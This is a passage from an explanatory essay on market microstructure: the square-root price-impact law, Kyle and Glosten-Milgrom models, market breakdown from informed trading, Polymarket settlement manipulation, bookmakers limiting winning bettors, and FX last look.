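At this size the trader gives up two-thirds of the edge in impact and keeps one-third, so the profit is *αQ*\*/3. For the share with $1 billion of daily volume, a volatility of 2% and a *Y* of 1, the results are:

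| Edge | Best purchase | Share of the day's volume | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% | $2.5 million | 0.25% | $800 |
| 0.25% | $15.6 million | 1.6% | $13,000 |
| 0.50% | $62.5 million | 6.25% | $104,000 |
| 1.00% | $250 million | 25% | $833,000 |

Profit grows with the cube of the edge, because when the edge doubles, the trader buys four times as much and earns twice as much on each dollar. One day with an edge of 0.5% is therefore worth eight days with an edge of 0.25%. The last row is an extrapolation, since nobody has good measurements for orders of a quarter of the day's volume. For this stock, the evidence covers edges of up to about 0.6%.

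A position two and a quarter times the most profitable size earns nothing, because its average price impact equals the trader's edge. With an edge of 0.25%, a trader would reach that point by buying $35 million.

The result is also sensitive to *Y*, which is squared in the formula. Bouchaud gives a value of about 0.5 for US shares, at which the 0.25% edge would support a position of $62.5 million and earn $52,000, four times the figures in the table. Estimates of *Y* vary enough that the dollar amounts are accurate only to within a factor of several, but the cube relation does not depend on *Y*.

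### The cost of getting out

A free exit is realistic when public news confirms the forecast and many people are willing to trade at the new price. Otherwise, the trader's own selling pushes the price back down. If selling has the same impact as buying, the best purchase and the profit both fall to a quarter of what they would be with a free exit. With the 0.5% edge, the best purchase is then $15.6 million and the profit is $26,000.

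Profit is proportional to the cube of the edge left after spreads and fees, so these costs take a larger share of the profit when the edge is small. A cost of 0.05% for buying and selling reduces an edge of 0.25% to 0.20% and the profit by almost half, to about $6,700. The same cost reduces the profit from an edge of 0.5% by only 27%.

The trader also cannot recover the cost by selling at the higher price that the purchase created, because impact fades. According to the evidence Lillo reviews, impact falls to about two-thirds of its peak by the end of the day and to perhaps one-third after 50 days, although by then random price movements make it hard to measure. Two-thirds of the peak is also the average impact the buyer paid. A buyer with no edge would therefore roughly break even at the day's closing price, but would then lose money by selling.

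### Why Kyle's model gives a straight line

In Kyle's model, market makers know that the informed trader orders a fixed number of shares for each dollar of edge. So each additional share bought raises their estimate of the stock's value, and therefore the price, by the same amount. The measured law instead averages over everyone who places large orders, including pension funds, hedgers and bad forecasters.

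The difference matters to anyone who estimates the cost of large trades from small ones. If a $15.6 million order moves the price by 0.25%, a $62.5 million order would move it by 1% under a linear model but by 0.5% under the square-root law. Sato and Kanazawa conclude that Kyle's *λ* makes markets look less liquid than they are for investors who split up large orders.

Impact in Kyle's model depends on the trader's reputation as well as the trader's orders. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive Market Impact*, points out that if the informed trader left the market for good, the order flow would carry different information and market makers would price it differently. The trader can therefore affect the price during a period without trading.

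This explains why the two approaches give different values for a better forecast. Kyle's market makers raise *λ* as the trader's forecasts improve, which limits the gain in profit. Profit would grow with the square of the edge if *λ* stayed fixed, and with the cube under a fixed square-root impact curve. So the cube relation holds only if a trader can forecast better without changing the curve. Whether that is possible depends on why orders move prices.

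### Whether orders move prices or predict them

Economists usually explain price impact by information, as Kyle did, with other traders raising their prices because the buyer may know something. In a stronger version that Lillo describes, orders don't move prices and only predict changes that would have happened anyway. Many physicists who study markets instead think impact is mechanical, because buying uses up the cheapest offers whatever the buyer's reason.

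Maitrier and colleagues tested the mechanical explanation by shuffling the account labels in the Tokyo data. This produced artificial metaorders, made of orders that belonged to no common plan. Their impact followed the same square-root curve as that of real metaorders, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which market participants detect a particular informed trader. But each order kept its real time and direction, so the shuffled data still contain any information in the order flow as a whole.

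A more direct test is to trade at random, since a random order cannot predict anything. Bouchaud reports that Capital Fund Management, the hedge fund where he works, did this in 2010 and 2011 and found that the random trades had the same short-term impact as its ordinary ones. The fund has not published the experiment. But Lillo cites a study in which the impact of uninformed trades faded to zero, while the impact of informed trades typically fades only in part. Most likely, an order moves the price at first whatever its motive, and the information behind it determines how much of the change lasts.

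One mechanical theory of why the curve is a square root assumes that the number of shares people are willing to sell at each price rises in proportion to that price's distance from the current one. To raise the price by *x*, a buyer then has to buy an amount proportional to *x*², so impact grows with the square root of the amount bought. The theory is called latent liquidity because most of these potential sellers have not yet posted an offer. As Lillo explains, its basic form has a serious problem, because it predicts a straight line until the trader accounts for about as much volume as the rest of the market, whereas in the data the square root begins at around a thousandth of that. In simulations, *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) finds that the law requires both traders who split their orders and new offers that replace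 those already taken.

*Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts from the fact that past price changes are almost useless for predicting future ones. If a trader's repeated orders created a predictable pattern, other traders would exploit it until it disappeared. The trader's effects on successive prices must then add up like the steps of a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps.

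Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk has a typical distance but no preferred direction, whereas the law concerns the average price move in the direction of the order. They argue that for a random walk to produce that average move, traders would have to work out which anonymous orders belong together. Bonart's theory also implies that a metaorder placed long after the trader's previous one should not follow the law. Capital Fund Management's data seem to contradict this, though Bouchaud and colleagues say they are rechecking. Six days after their paper, Bonart published a model in which many traders, each with a little information, together remove the pattern without any of them identifying its source. He also noted that nobody has yet made the most informative comparison, between the market as a whole and a trader whose orders follow a very different pattern over time.

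The dispute matters to a trader whom others know to be right. If impact is mechanical, this trader pays the same as anyone else as long as the orders are anonymous, and the cube relation applies up to the largest orders measured. If impact reflects information, the curve depends on the average quality of large orders. One excellent forecaster still benefits from being mixed in with worse ones, but the curve will steepen as good forecasts make up more of the order flow. Under either explanation, sellers who can recognise the trader's orders will ask for the forecast price, so the trade will earn nothing.

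In Bonart's theory, impact grows with the square root of order size when orders carry no information, but more nearly in proportion to size when the edge is large compared with the impact. A trader who measured costs on small, well-informed orders and scaled them up by the square root would therefore underestimate the cost of larger ones. Bonart also warns that past measurements may become useless after a fundamental change in a trader's style or capital. A forecaster makes such a change by doubling the edge and placing orders four times as large, as the formula recommends.

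### Trading quickly or slowly

The analysis so far assumes that the trader's edge stays constant while they buy. In practice, forecasts lose value as other people reach the same conclusion or the predicted event arrives.

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 2001) gives the standard analysis of how fast to trade. It assumes that trading faster costs more per share, while trading more slowly exposes the investor to random price changes for longer. The best schedule minimises the expected cost plus a penalty for risk, so an investor who dislikes risk trades quickly at first and then slows down.

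*Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Nicolae Gârleanu and Lasse Heje Pedersen, 2013) added forecasts that fade. In each period, the trader moves only part of the way towards a target, which reflects the positions that would be ideal now and later if trading were free. A forecast that lasts a month gets more weight than an equally strong one that lasts a day, because the trader would have to pay to enter the short-lived position and soon pay again to leave it.

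As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose an edge of 0.5% disappears evenly over five days. Buying the whole position in one day costs an average of 0.2% in impact, and taking twice as long halves that cost. Shares are bought, on average, halfway through the buying period, so each day of buying reduces the average edge by 0.05 percentage points.

| Days spent buying | Edge lost by waiting | Impact paid | Edge kept |
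| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

Spreading the order over two days is best. That would fall to about 1.4 days if the edge faded twice as fast, and rise to about 2.8 days if the order were twice as large.

The best time to spend on an order thus grows with the square root of its size, and Xavier Gabaix and colleagues once proposed that this explains the square-root law. If the price rises steadily while informed traders buy, larger orders take longer and so coincide with more of the rise. Bouchaud gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. It implies that impact builds up in a straight line within a single metaorder, but impact follows a square root there too. Also, most of his fund's orders are based on long-term forecasts, which are little help in predicting price changes within a day.

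The square-root law largely contradicts the example's assumption that slower trading is cheaper. Bouchaud and colleagues compare two orders of equal size, one carried out at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. A common type of model predicts that the faster order will have about three times the impact, but they report no such difference in the data. If so, a trader whose edge is fading gains nothing by waiting and should buy as fast as possible within the range where the law holds.

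That range still limits traders who must buy quickly. Suppose the 0.5% edge on the share that trades $1 billion a day will last only an hour. About $154 million of the share trades in an average hour. The best purchase of $62.5 million would be 41% of that volume, far beyond the conditions in which researchers have tested the law. A trader who stays below 10% of the hour's volume can buy only about $15 million, and would earn about $51,000 instead of $104,000.

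An edge that lasts for weeks lets the trader buy, wait for the price impact to fade, and buy again. If a third of the first purchase's impact remains, the trader has two-thirds of the original edge left, and a second purchase can earn about $31,000. If the impact has faded completely, the second purchase can earn another $104,000.

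## How market makers and ordinary traders respond to better-informed orders

An informed trader can only take offers that other people keep posting. On an anonymous exchange, market makers cannot tell which orders come from the best forecasters, so they cannot refuse them and can only charge everyone a wider spread or offer to trade smaller amounts. Some ordinary traders then stop trading because it costs more than it is worth to them. Informed traders' profits come from ordinary traders' losses, so beyond some point more informed trading brings in less money, and it can even close a market.

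### How informed trading sets the spread

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed how a market maker who knows less than some customers can still break even. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $0 or $100. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one unit. A share *μ* of them know the value, so they buy if it is $100 and sell if it is $0. The others are liquidity traders, who are equally likely to buy or sell. Market makers compete until they earn zero profit on average.

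If the asset is worth $100, all the informed traders and half the liquidity traders buy, so the next trader is a buyer with probability *μ* + (1 − *μ*)/2, or (1 + *μ*)/2. If the asset is worth $0, only half the liquidity traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *μ*)/2. The two values were initially equally likely, so once a buyer appears, the chance that the asset is worth $100 is (1 + *μ*)/2. The market maker breaks even by asking 50(1 + *μ*) dollars. The same reasoning for a seller gives a bid of 50(1 − *μ*) dollars.

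An informed buyer pays $50(1 + *μ*) for an asset worth $100 and gains $50(1 − *μ*). Since a share *μ* of arriving traders are informed, informed traders' profit averaged over all arrivals is $50*μ*(1 − *μ*).

| Share informed | Bid | Ask | Gain per informed trade | Informed profit per arrival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $47.50 | $52.50 | $47.50 | $2.38 |
| 20% | $40.00 | $60.00 | $40.00 | $8.00 |
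| 50% | $25.00 | $75.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| 80% | $10.00 | $90.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| 100% | $0.00 | $100.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

Informed traders' combined profit comes from liquidity traders' losses, and it peaks when half of all traders are informed. Beyond that point, each liquidity trader loses more, but there are too few of them to keep the total from falling.

These figures cover only the first trade. With 20% of traders informed, a purchase raises the market maker's estimate from $50 to $60, and the next customer can sell at $50 or buy at about $69. Informed traders earn more as a group when they are a smaller share of traders, because the price takes longer to reflect what they know. If trading continues until the price reaches the true value, they earn about $1,320 in total when they are 5% of arrivals, $280 at 20%, and $70 at 50%. The market maker needs roughly 590 trades to become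 95% sure of the value when 5% of traders are informed, 36 at 20%, and 5 at 50%.

### When ordinary traders stop trading

The liquidity traders in this example accept any price. Suppose instead that each will trade only at a price within $10 of the expected value of $50. Trading costs them half the spread, or 50*μ* dollars, so they all leave once informed traders exceed 20% of arrivals. A market maker with only informed customers would lose money at any price between $0 and $100, so the market closes. The informed traders' profit on the first trade falls from $8 per arrival when their share is 20% to nothing when it is 21%.

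Some people need to trade more urgently than others. Suppose instead that the liquidity traders' limits are spread evenly between $0 and $40. As the spread widens, those with the weakest reasons to trade leave first. Informed traders then make up more of the remaining customers, so the market maker has to widen the spread again, and more people leave. The process settles at these figures:

| Share of arrivals informed | Cost of trading to a liquidity trader | Liquidity traders who still trade | Informed profit per arrival |
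| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $5.74 | 86% | $4.43 |
| 20% | $13.82 | 65% | $7.24 |
| 25% | $20.00 | 50% | $7.50 |
| 27% | $24.10 | 40% | $6.99 |
| 28% | no market | 0% | $0.00 |

The market closes suddenly between 27% and 28%. Just before it closes, about a third of the liquidity traders are still trading, and some of them would have paid nearly $40. It closes because there are too few of them to cover what the informed traders take.

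Bhattacharya and Spiegel (1991), in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Market Breakdowns*, showed that such a collapse can also happen when the asset has more than two possible values. In their model, an insider trades partly on private information and partly to hedge, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. If the information motive is too strong relative to the hedging motive, outsiders will not trade under any price schedule in a broad class, including curved ones.

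Ordinary traders can also stay in the market but trade less. Spiegel and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Informed Speculation and Hedging in a Noncompetitive Securities Market*, replaced the liquidity traders in Kyle's model with hedgers, who trade to reduce risk and choose how much to trade. Hedgers place smaller orders when price impact rises, and additional informed traders can leave them worse off.

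Hedgers could cancel the benefit of a better forecast by trading less. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, improving the forecast's correlation with the value from 0.5 to 1 doubled the profit to $250,000. If hedgers responded by halving their orders, the profit would fall back to $125,000, and price impact would be four times what it was before the forecast improved.

Feys (2025), in *Axiomatic Market Making*, derived a more general condition for a market to function. One part of the spread covers the cost of holding unwanted inventory and is larger when trades are rare. Another part is proportional to the informed share. Both grow with the variance of the asset's value, and the market freezes when their sum exceeds the widest spread customers will accept. In the example with a $10 limit, an inventory cost of $2 per trade would close the market at an informed share of 16% instead of 20%.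 A jump in volatility could close it without any new informed traders.

### How market makers respond in prediction markets

Prediction markets are a good place to test these ideas. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, much like the $0-or-$100 asset, so researchers can calculate exactly who won and who lost.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. The contract pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. In early 2026 the result depended on the price at a single instant, so a trader who held the contract could try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin in the last few seconds. Such a trader has private information about the outcome, just as an activist investor has about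 a coming campaign.

Market makers on Polymarket seem to have protected themselves by offering to trade less. In about 6% of the five-minute periods, the contract still traded between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small move could decide the outcome. In those last ten seconds, depth was about 64% lower than in contracts whose outcome was clearer, after allowing for the usual pattern within each period. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) also interprets this as market makers avoiding the risk of a move that could flip the result.

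Over the same seconds, depth on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, was about 19% *higher*. Someone who buys Bitcoin to win a bet has no special knowledge of Bitcoin's value, and about a quarter of the price change in these close contests reversed within ten seconds. So market makers on Binance welcomed the same trader who was dangerous to those on Polymarket.

Manipulation may not explain the whole 64%. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) compared depth across many Polymarket contracts and found that it depended on a contract's duration, trading volume and price, but not on closeness to the end in itself. Its estimates imply that a contract priced at 50 cents has about four-fifths less depth than a similar one priced at 95 cents. Contracts that are still undecided near the end would therefore have thinner order books even if nobody manipulated the price of Bitcoin.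 Market makers are also most at risk from ordinary fast traders when a small change in Bitcoin's price can decide the result.

Dai and colleagues then calculated each account's profit. They classified a period as manipulated if the imbalance of Bitcoin orders in its last ten seconds, relative to the rest of the period, was in the top 10%. The figures cover 56 days from February to April 2026.

| Group | Accounts | Profit in manipulated periods | Profit in other periods |
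| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely manipulators | 821 | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Ordinary traders bore almost all of the loss, as the theory predicts. But Dai and colleagues identified the likely manipulators partly by their profits in manipulated periods, so the group was bound to look profitable in those periods. A rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which soon covered the last 60 seconds, and this made a late push much less effective. The unusual order flow largely disappeared. Accounts that met the same definition in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but only $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Any group chosen for past profits would probably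 do worse later, but luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop at the same time as the pushes stopped.

On Kalshi, a federally regulated US prediction market, market makers do not withdraw from the contracts with the most informed trading. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analysed 41.6 million trades there, comparing contracts about one person or company with contracts about things like inflation or a stock index, where private information is scarcer. One contract about a person was on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. The price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30 as members of his stepson's fraternity, who had heard about the family's plans, bet on "no".

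Orders moved prices more in the personal contracts than in the broader contracts, a sign of better-informed trading. Yet spreads were only modestly wider, and market makers earned more per contract, 1.91 cents compared with 0.82 cents. Their average loss in the personal contracts (23.13 cents) was larger than their average gain (16.34 cents), but they won 63.4% of the time, often enough to profit overall.

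The market makers could afford their losses to informed traders because the other customers who accepted their offers in the personal contracts predictably paid too much for "yes" at every price level. This overpayment covered the informed traders' gains and still left the market makers a profit. Customers who do not realise a bet is overpriced also have little reason to leave. Markets with many such customers can therefore support more informed trading than the $10 example suggests, at least until those customers run out of money or notice their losses.

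Some markets may already have lost their ordinary traders. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that prices were more accurate in markets with wider spreads. It attributes this to niche subjects attracting informed specialists instead of the general public. The wide spreads might have kept the public away, or the public might never have been interested in the subjects.

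In a simulated market, market makers' profits fluctuated but tended to rise as more traders became informed. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, trained software market makers by trial and error and found that informed orders hurt them most when few traders were informed. They suggest that profits rose because informed orders correct the price quickly, so market makers spend less time offering to trade at a wrong price.

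I would not rely on this result when the share of informed traders is very high, because the simulated informed traders keep trading when the price is right. They place orders as often as uninformed traders and pay the same spread, even if everyone is informed. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, a trader who knows that the price is right has nothing to gain by paying the spread. The simulation may describe informed people who also need cash or want to hedge, but not traders who place orders only when they have an edge.

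### People who cannot understand AI traders

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the August Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, Brunnermeier (2026) gives another reason people might leave. He considers a future in which AI traders can predict how people will act, but people cannot work out why the AI traders act as they do. He calls this asymmetric understanding.

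Uninformed traders can normally protect themselves by learning from prices, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but only if they know roughly how other traders' information gets into the price. Brunnermeier argues that they would lose the ability to learn from prices if much of the trading followed rules that no human could interpret. Fewer people would then take part, and markets would break down sooner. Some might move to exchanges that exclude AI traders. Liquidity would fall whether they moved or stopped trading.

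He also expects people to do less to steady prices. A human trader who sees a price drop for no good reason may buy, which limits the fall. If AI traders might have caused the drop for reasons nobody can understand, buying is riskier, because the price could fall further before it recovers.

Glosten and Milgrom's model supports only part of this argument. Its liquidity traders do not need to understand the informed ones, because they can see the cost of trading in the spread. Confusion among market makers does more harm. Suppose liquidity traders will pay at most $10, as before, and 10% of traders are informed. A market maker who knew this would charge $5 per trade, and liquidity traders would keep trading. One who feared the figure was 25% would charge $12.50 and lose every liquidity trader. The market maker might never discover the mistake, since there would be no ordinary trades to learn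 from.

Brunnermeier proposes separate markets, one for slow and simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI market failed, people could still trade in the slow one, and enough of them would have kept their trading skills to make it a usable fallback. A regulator could also more credibly threaten to switch off AI trading if essential business could move to the other market. He accepts that a single market offers the most liquidity and the best sharing of risk, so separation would make markets less efficient in normal times but somewhat safer in a crisis.

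Suppose a market has 150 AI forecasters, 50 well-informed people and 800 liquidity traders. When they all trade together, 20% are informed and trading costs $10. If the AI forecasters have to trade elsewhere, only 50 of the remaining 850 traders are informed, and the cost falls to about $2.94. The liquidity traders save about $7 each, while the AI forecasters have nobody left to profit from.

That saving assumes market making costs nothing. Algorithms now do most of it, as Brunnermeier notes, and if human market makers needed an extra $7 per trade to cover their costs, the liquidity traders would be no better off. The AI forecasters would also have a strong incentive to get around the rule by having a person enter their orders. Brunnermeier expects many traders to be part human and part machine, which would make the boundary between the two hard to enforce.

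He describes all this as a speculative bad case to prepare for, and thinks AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. The paper includes no measurements of people leaving markets because of AI traders.

### Becoming the market maker

A forecaster can post a bid instead of buying at the market maker's ask. Suppose that 20% of traders are informed, so market makers bid $40 and ask $60, and that a forecaster knows the asset is worth $100. Buying at the ask earns $40, while bidding slightly more than $40 earns almost $60 if a liquidity trader sells at that price. However, the bid may go unfilled because other informed traders can push the price up before a seller arrives. Other traders can also see the higher bid and may revise their own prices in response.

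A good forecast is useful to a market maker even when the price is about right. The market maker can use the forecast to withdraw an offer before a better-informed trader accepts it. A market maker that loses less to these traders can charge less than its rivals and attract more customers. It might even reopen a market that informed trading had closed.

But becoming the market maker does not increase what liquidity traders are willing to pay. In the earlier example, the most they will pay is spread evenly between $0 and $40. If trading costs *c* dollars, a fraction 1 − *c*/40 of them trade, so the average payment per arriving liquidity trader is *c*(1 − *c*/40). This average peaks at $10, when trading costs $20 and half of them trade. In the table above, informed traders already collect that much when they are 25% of arrivals, because their $7.50 per arrival equals $10 per liquidity trader.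 A forecaster who becomes the market maker can take over this income but cannot increase it. Competition from an equally good forecaster would reduce it, because each would try to undercut the other.

On prediction markets, most of the money goes to people who post offers. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders tended to post limit orders that turned out well, while unsuccessful ones tended to use market orders. After looking closely at the most successful accounts, Akey and colleagues concluded that inside information was unlikely to explain those accounts' results. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *The Economics of the Kalshi Prediction Market*, found that Kalshi traders who posted offers also earned higher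 returns than those who accepted them.

Regular market makers in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract earned little from the spread itself. Zang and colleagues followed the contract for about a day, during which 15,134 accounts made 738,393 trades. The regular market makers gained $45,300, and retail traders lost $66,700. About 91% of the market makers' profit came from contracts they still held at the end, and less than 9% came from buying and selling before then. The side they held won 56.8% of the time.

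So a market maker in these contracts is largely a forecaster already. Bartlett and O'Hara report that market makers on Kalshi also usually keep their positions until the result is known. An informed customer then costs them the whole difference between the price and the outcome, which a spread of a few cents cannot cover. They need to know which side their customers overpay for on average. This is easier than predicting each event, and a trader with better forecasts of the events should have a further advantage.

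Market makers' profits in the Bitcoin contract, one of Polymarket's busiest, are modest for a large investor. If every day were like the one in Zang and colleagues' sample, the contract's regular market makers would together earn about $16.5 million a year. The 227 market makers that Dai and colleagues identified made a net $2.5 million in 56 days, or about $16 million a year. The close agreement is partly luck, because the studies define market makers differently and one covers a single day, but both suggest an annual total in the low tens of millions of dollars.

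Posting offers doesn't guarantee a profit either. Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), based on a discussion with three of the researchers behind the 588-million-trade study, reports that Polymarket's biggest losers also act as market makers. This would make sense if they, too, hold positions to the end, because a market maker with poor forecasts will keep buying the losing side from better-informed customers.

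Luck also accounts for many of the largest gains. An academic study reported by crypto.news compared Polymarket accounts' records with what they would have earned if the direction of each trade had been random. The researchers judged only 12% of the top earners skilled, and about 60% of the "lucky winners" lost money on a different set of events.

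## Dealers and bookmakers that recognise winning customers

A market maker that knows who is trading can protect itself from informed customers by refusing them, limiting how much they trade or quoting them a worse price, without charging everyone else more. In the earlier example of an asset worth $0 or $100, with 20% of traders informed, a market maker that cannot identify its customers must charge $10 per trade to break even. If it could recognise and refuse every informed trader, it could break even while charging nothing. If it recognised and refused only half of them, 10 informed traders would remain for every 80 liquidity traders, and the charge would fall to about $5.56. The refused traders would earn nothing, and the remaining informed traders would earn $44.44 per trade instead of $40.

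### Betting against the bookmakers' own odds

Bookmakers take the other side of their customers' bets and know who each customer is. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) describes a way to profit from football betting without forecasting matches, and records how the bookmakers responded.

They started from the fact that bookmakers' odds, averaged together, predict results very well. Odds of 2.00 return $2 for each $1 staked, so average odds of 2.00 on a home win suggest a chance of about 50%. The actual chance is usually a little over 3 percentage points lower, because the odds include the bookmakers' profit margin. But a single bookmaker sometimes offers much better odds than the others, either to attract customers or because too many people have bet on the other team. Kaunitz and colleagues subtracted 5 percentage points from the chance implied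 by the average odds, which they called the consensus probability, and placed a bet whenever

best odds > 1/(consensus probability − 0.05)

When the average odds on the home team were 2.00, they would bet on it if any bookmaker offered more than 2.22. At 2.25, a bet on a team with a 46.7% chance of winning returns about $1.05 on average for each dollar staked.

They tested the rule in four ways, using odds from up to 32 bookmakers and a stake of $50 per bet.

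| Test | Period | Bets | Profit | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation with the final odds before each match | January 2005 to June 2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Simulation with odds from one to five hours before | September 2015 to February 2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Practice bets without money | March to April 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real bets | April to September 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 7.2% |

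(The paper gives 8.5% for the real bets, but $957.50 on 265 bets of $50 is 7.2%.)

The first simulation covered 479,440 matches in 818 leagues. It probably overstates the method's profit slightly, because Kaunitz and colleagues chose the 5-point margin by trying different values on historical matches. The second simulation used new matches, and random bets at the best available odds would have made as much profit less than one time in a million. The live results are much weaker evidence, because random betting would have done as well as the practice and real bets combined about one time in 11.

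The simulations also assumed that bookmakers would accept every bet. Within months of the first real bets, bookmakers began to inspect the bets by hand, refuse them or accept only part of the $50 stake. William Hill offered to take about $24, Interwetten $11.11, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues gave up. At $1.25 each, the bets in the second simulation would have earned about $870 in six months instead of almost $35,000.

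### How many accounts bookmakers restrict

In *Commercial restrictions by betting operators*, Rhodes (2025), the chief executive of Britain's Gambling Commission, published figures from some of the largest online bookmakers. They had restricted 643,779 of the 14.9 million accounts that placed a bet in 2024, or 4.3%. The most common restriction was a lower maximum stake, and in nearly three-fifths of those cases the new maximum was less than a tenth of the normal one. The bookmakers also closed about half of the restricted accounts.

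About 47% of restricted accounts were in profit, compared with 25% of all accounts. These figures imply that bookmakers restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of those in loss. Most customers who were ahead were therefore not restricted, presumably because bookmakers thought they had been lucky. About half of the restricted customers had lost money, so bookmakers do not always wait for a customer to win before restricting them.

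Data from Massachusetts suggest that bookmakers set limits partly by whether a customer "beats the closing line", which means betting at better odds than those available when the match starts. A customer who bets on a team at 2.25 has beaten the closing line if the odds fall to 2.10 by the start, whether or not the team wins. In an analysis of the state's bookmakers included in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lower limits than the standard ones, and customers who did not were more likely to have higher limits. Bookmakers had limited only 0.64% of accounts, but they had cut about 70% of those to less than a quarter of the standard stake. Most customers' limits stayed the same over the next six months, even when their record against the closing line changed substantially.

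The closing line can reveal skill much sooner than profits can. A bettor with a 5% edge on even-money bets needs about 1,600 bets before the profit is two standard errors above zero. A bookmaker that compares the bettor's odds with the closing odds after every match may recognise the same person within a few dozen bets.

British law allows these practices. Rhodes pointed out that businesses may not discriminate on certain protected characteristics, but these do not include skill at betting. In December 2025, the Massachusetts commission voted for a draft rule that would make bookmakers tell customers about their limits. Dorson (2025), in *Massachusetts To Require Operators To Inform Patrons If, Why They Are Limited*, reported that the rule would not affect the limits themselves.

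The commission had also discussed Australian rules on minimum bets in racing. A consultant warned that bookmakers might respond to such rules by making their product worse for recreational customers (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, *Meeting Minutes*, 2025). Adverse selection similarly makes an anonymous exchange worse for ordinary traders. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reports that the consultant preferred allowing betting exchanges and prediction markets. Customers of these markets bet against one another, as they do in racetrack pools, so the operator has little reason to turn winners away.

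### Last look and personal prices in currency trading

Currency dealers have a milder version of the bookmaker's right to refuse. A dealer sends prices to many clients at once and can still decline when a client asks to trade at one of them. According to the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021), the dealer uses this "last look" to check whether the request is valid and the client has enough credit, and whether the quoted price is still close to the current one.

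Suppose a dealer offers euros at $1.1002, and the market price rises to $1.1006 before a client's request arrives. Selling €1 million at the old price would cost the dealer $400. If the change exceeds the dealer's tolerance, the dealer rejects the trade, and the client may have to pay the higher price. Some dealers also reject trades when the price has moved too far in their favour, while others reject only trades that would lose them money.

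In *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, Barzykin (2026), who works at the bank HSBC, writes that dealers now usually decide on a request as soon as it arrives, but still set a tolerance for price changes while it is in transit. His model treats this tolerance as an option that the dealer can use against clients who react to out-of-date prices. With figures typical of a heavily traded currency pair, the dealer has no reason to reject any trades if the quotes are at most a tenth of a second old. When the quotes are older, the dealer rejects some trades and can offer a narrower spread on the rest. However, clients send fewer requests to a dealer that rejects too many of them.

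Last look therefore protects dealers against traders who can forecast prices a fraction of a second ahead. It takes little from a trader who expects the euro to rise over the next week, because the price will usually not have moved by the time the dealer decides whether to accept the trade. The dealer can still refuse that trader's future business or charge them more.

Dealers charge clients different prices, but often for reasons other than forecasting skill. In *Discriminatory Pricing of Over-The-Counter Derivatives*, Hau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017) studied currency contracts that companies buy directly from dealers. The median client paid 10.9 pips more than large, well-known companies, or about $1,090 on a €1 million contract against the dollar. They attributed this to the client's lack of sophistication, and the difference disappeared when clients used electronic platforms on which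 several dealers compete.

Other evidence suggests that dealers also charge better-informed clients more. *Informed Traders and Dealers in the FX Forward Market* (Collin-Dufresne, Hoffman and Vogel, 2020) examines contracts to exchange euros and dollars at a later date, using European records that identify both sides of each trade. It compares the markup that clients paid over the market price with how far the price moved in the client's favour over the next day, both in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

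| Type of client | Price move in the client's favour | Markup paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-financial companies | 1.17 | 3.28 |
| Investment funds | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Insurers and pension funds | −0.76 | 0.09 |

Dealers charged higher markups to clients whose trades better predicted the price, and for companies and funds the markup exceeded the next day's entire gain. The companies may have paid more partly because they were unsophisticated, as Hau and colleagues found. But that cannot explain why, even among one client's trades with one dealer, higher markups came before larger price moves in the client's favour.

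### Retail orders that never reach the exchange

In the US stock market, dealers instead pick out the customers they want. Many brokers send individual investors' orders to firms called wholesalers, which trade against the orders themselves and often pay the broker for them. Wholesalers value these orders because they carry little information about where the price is going.

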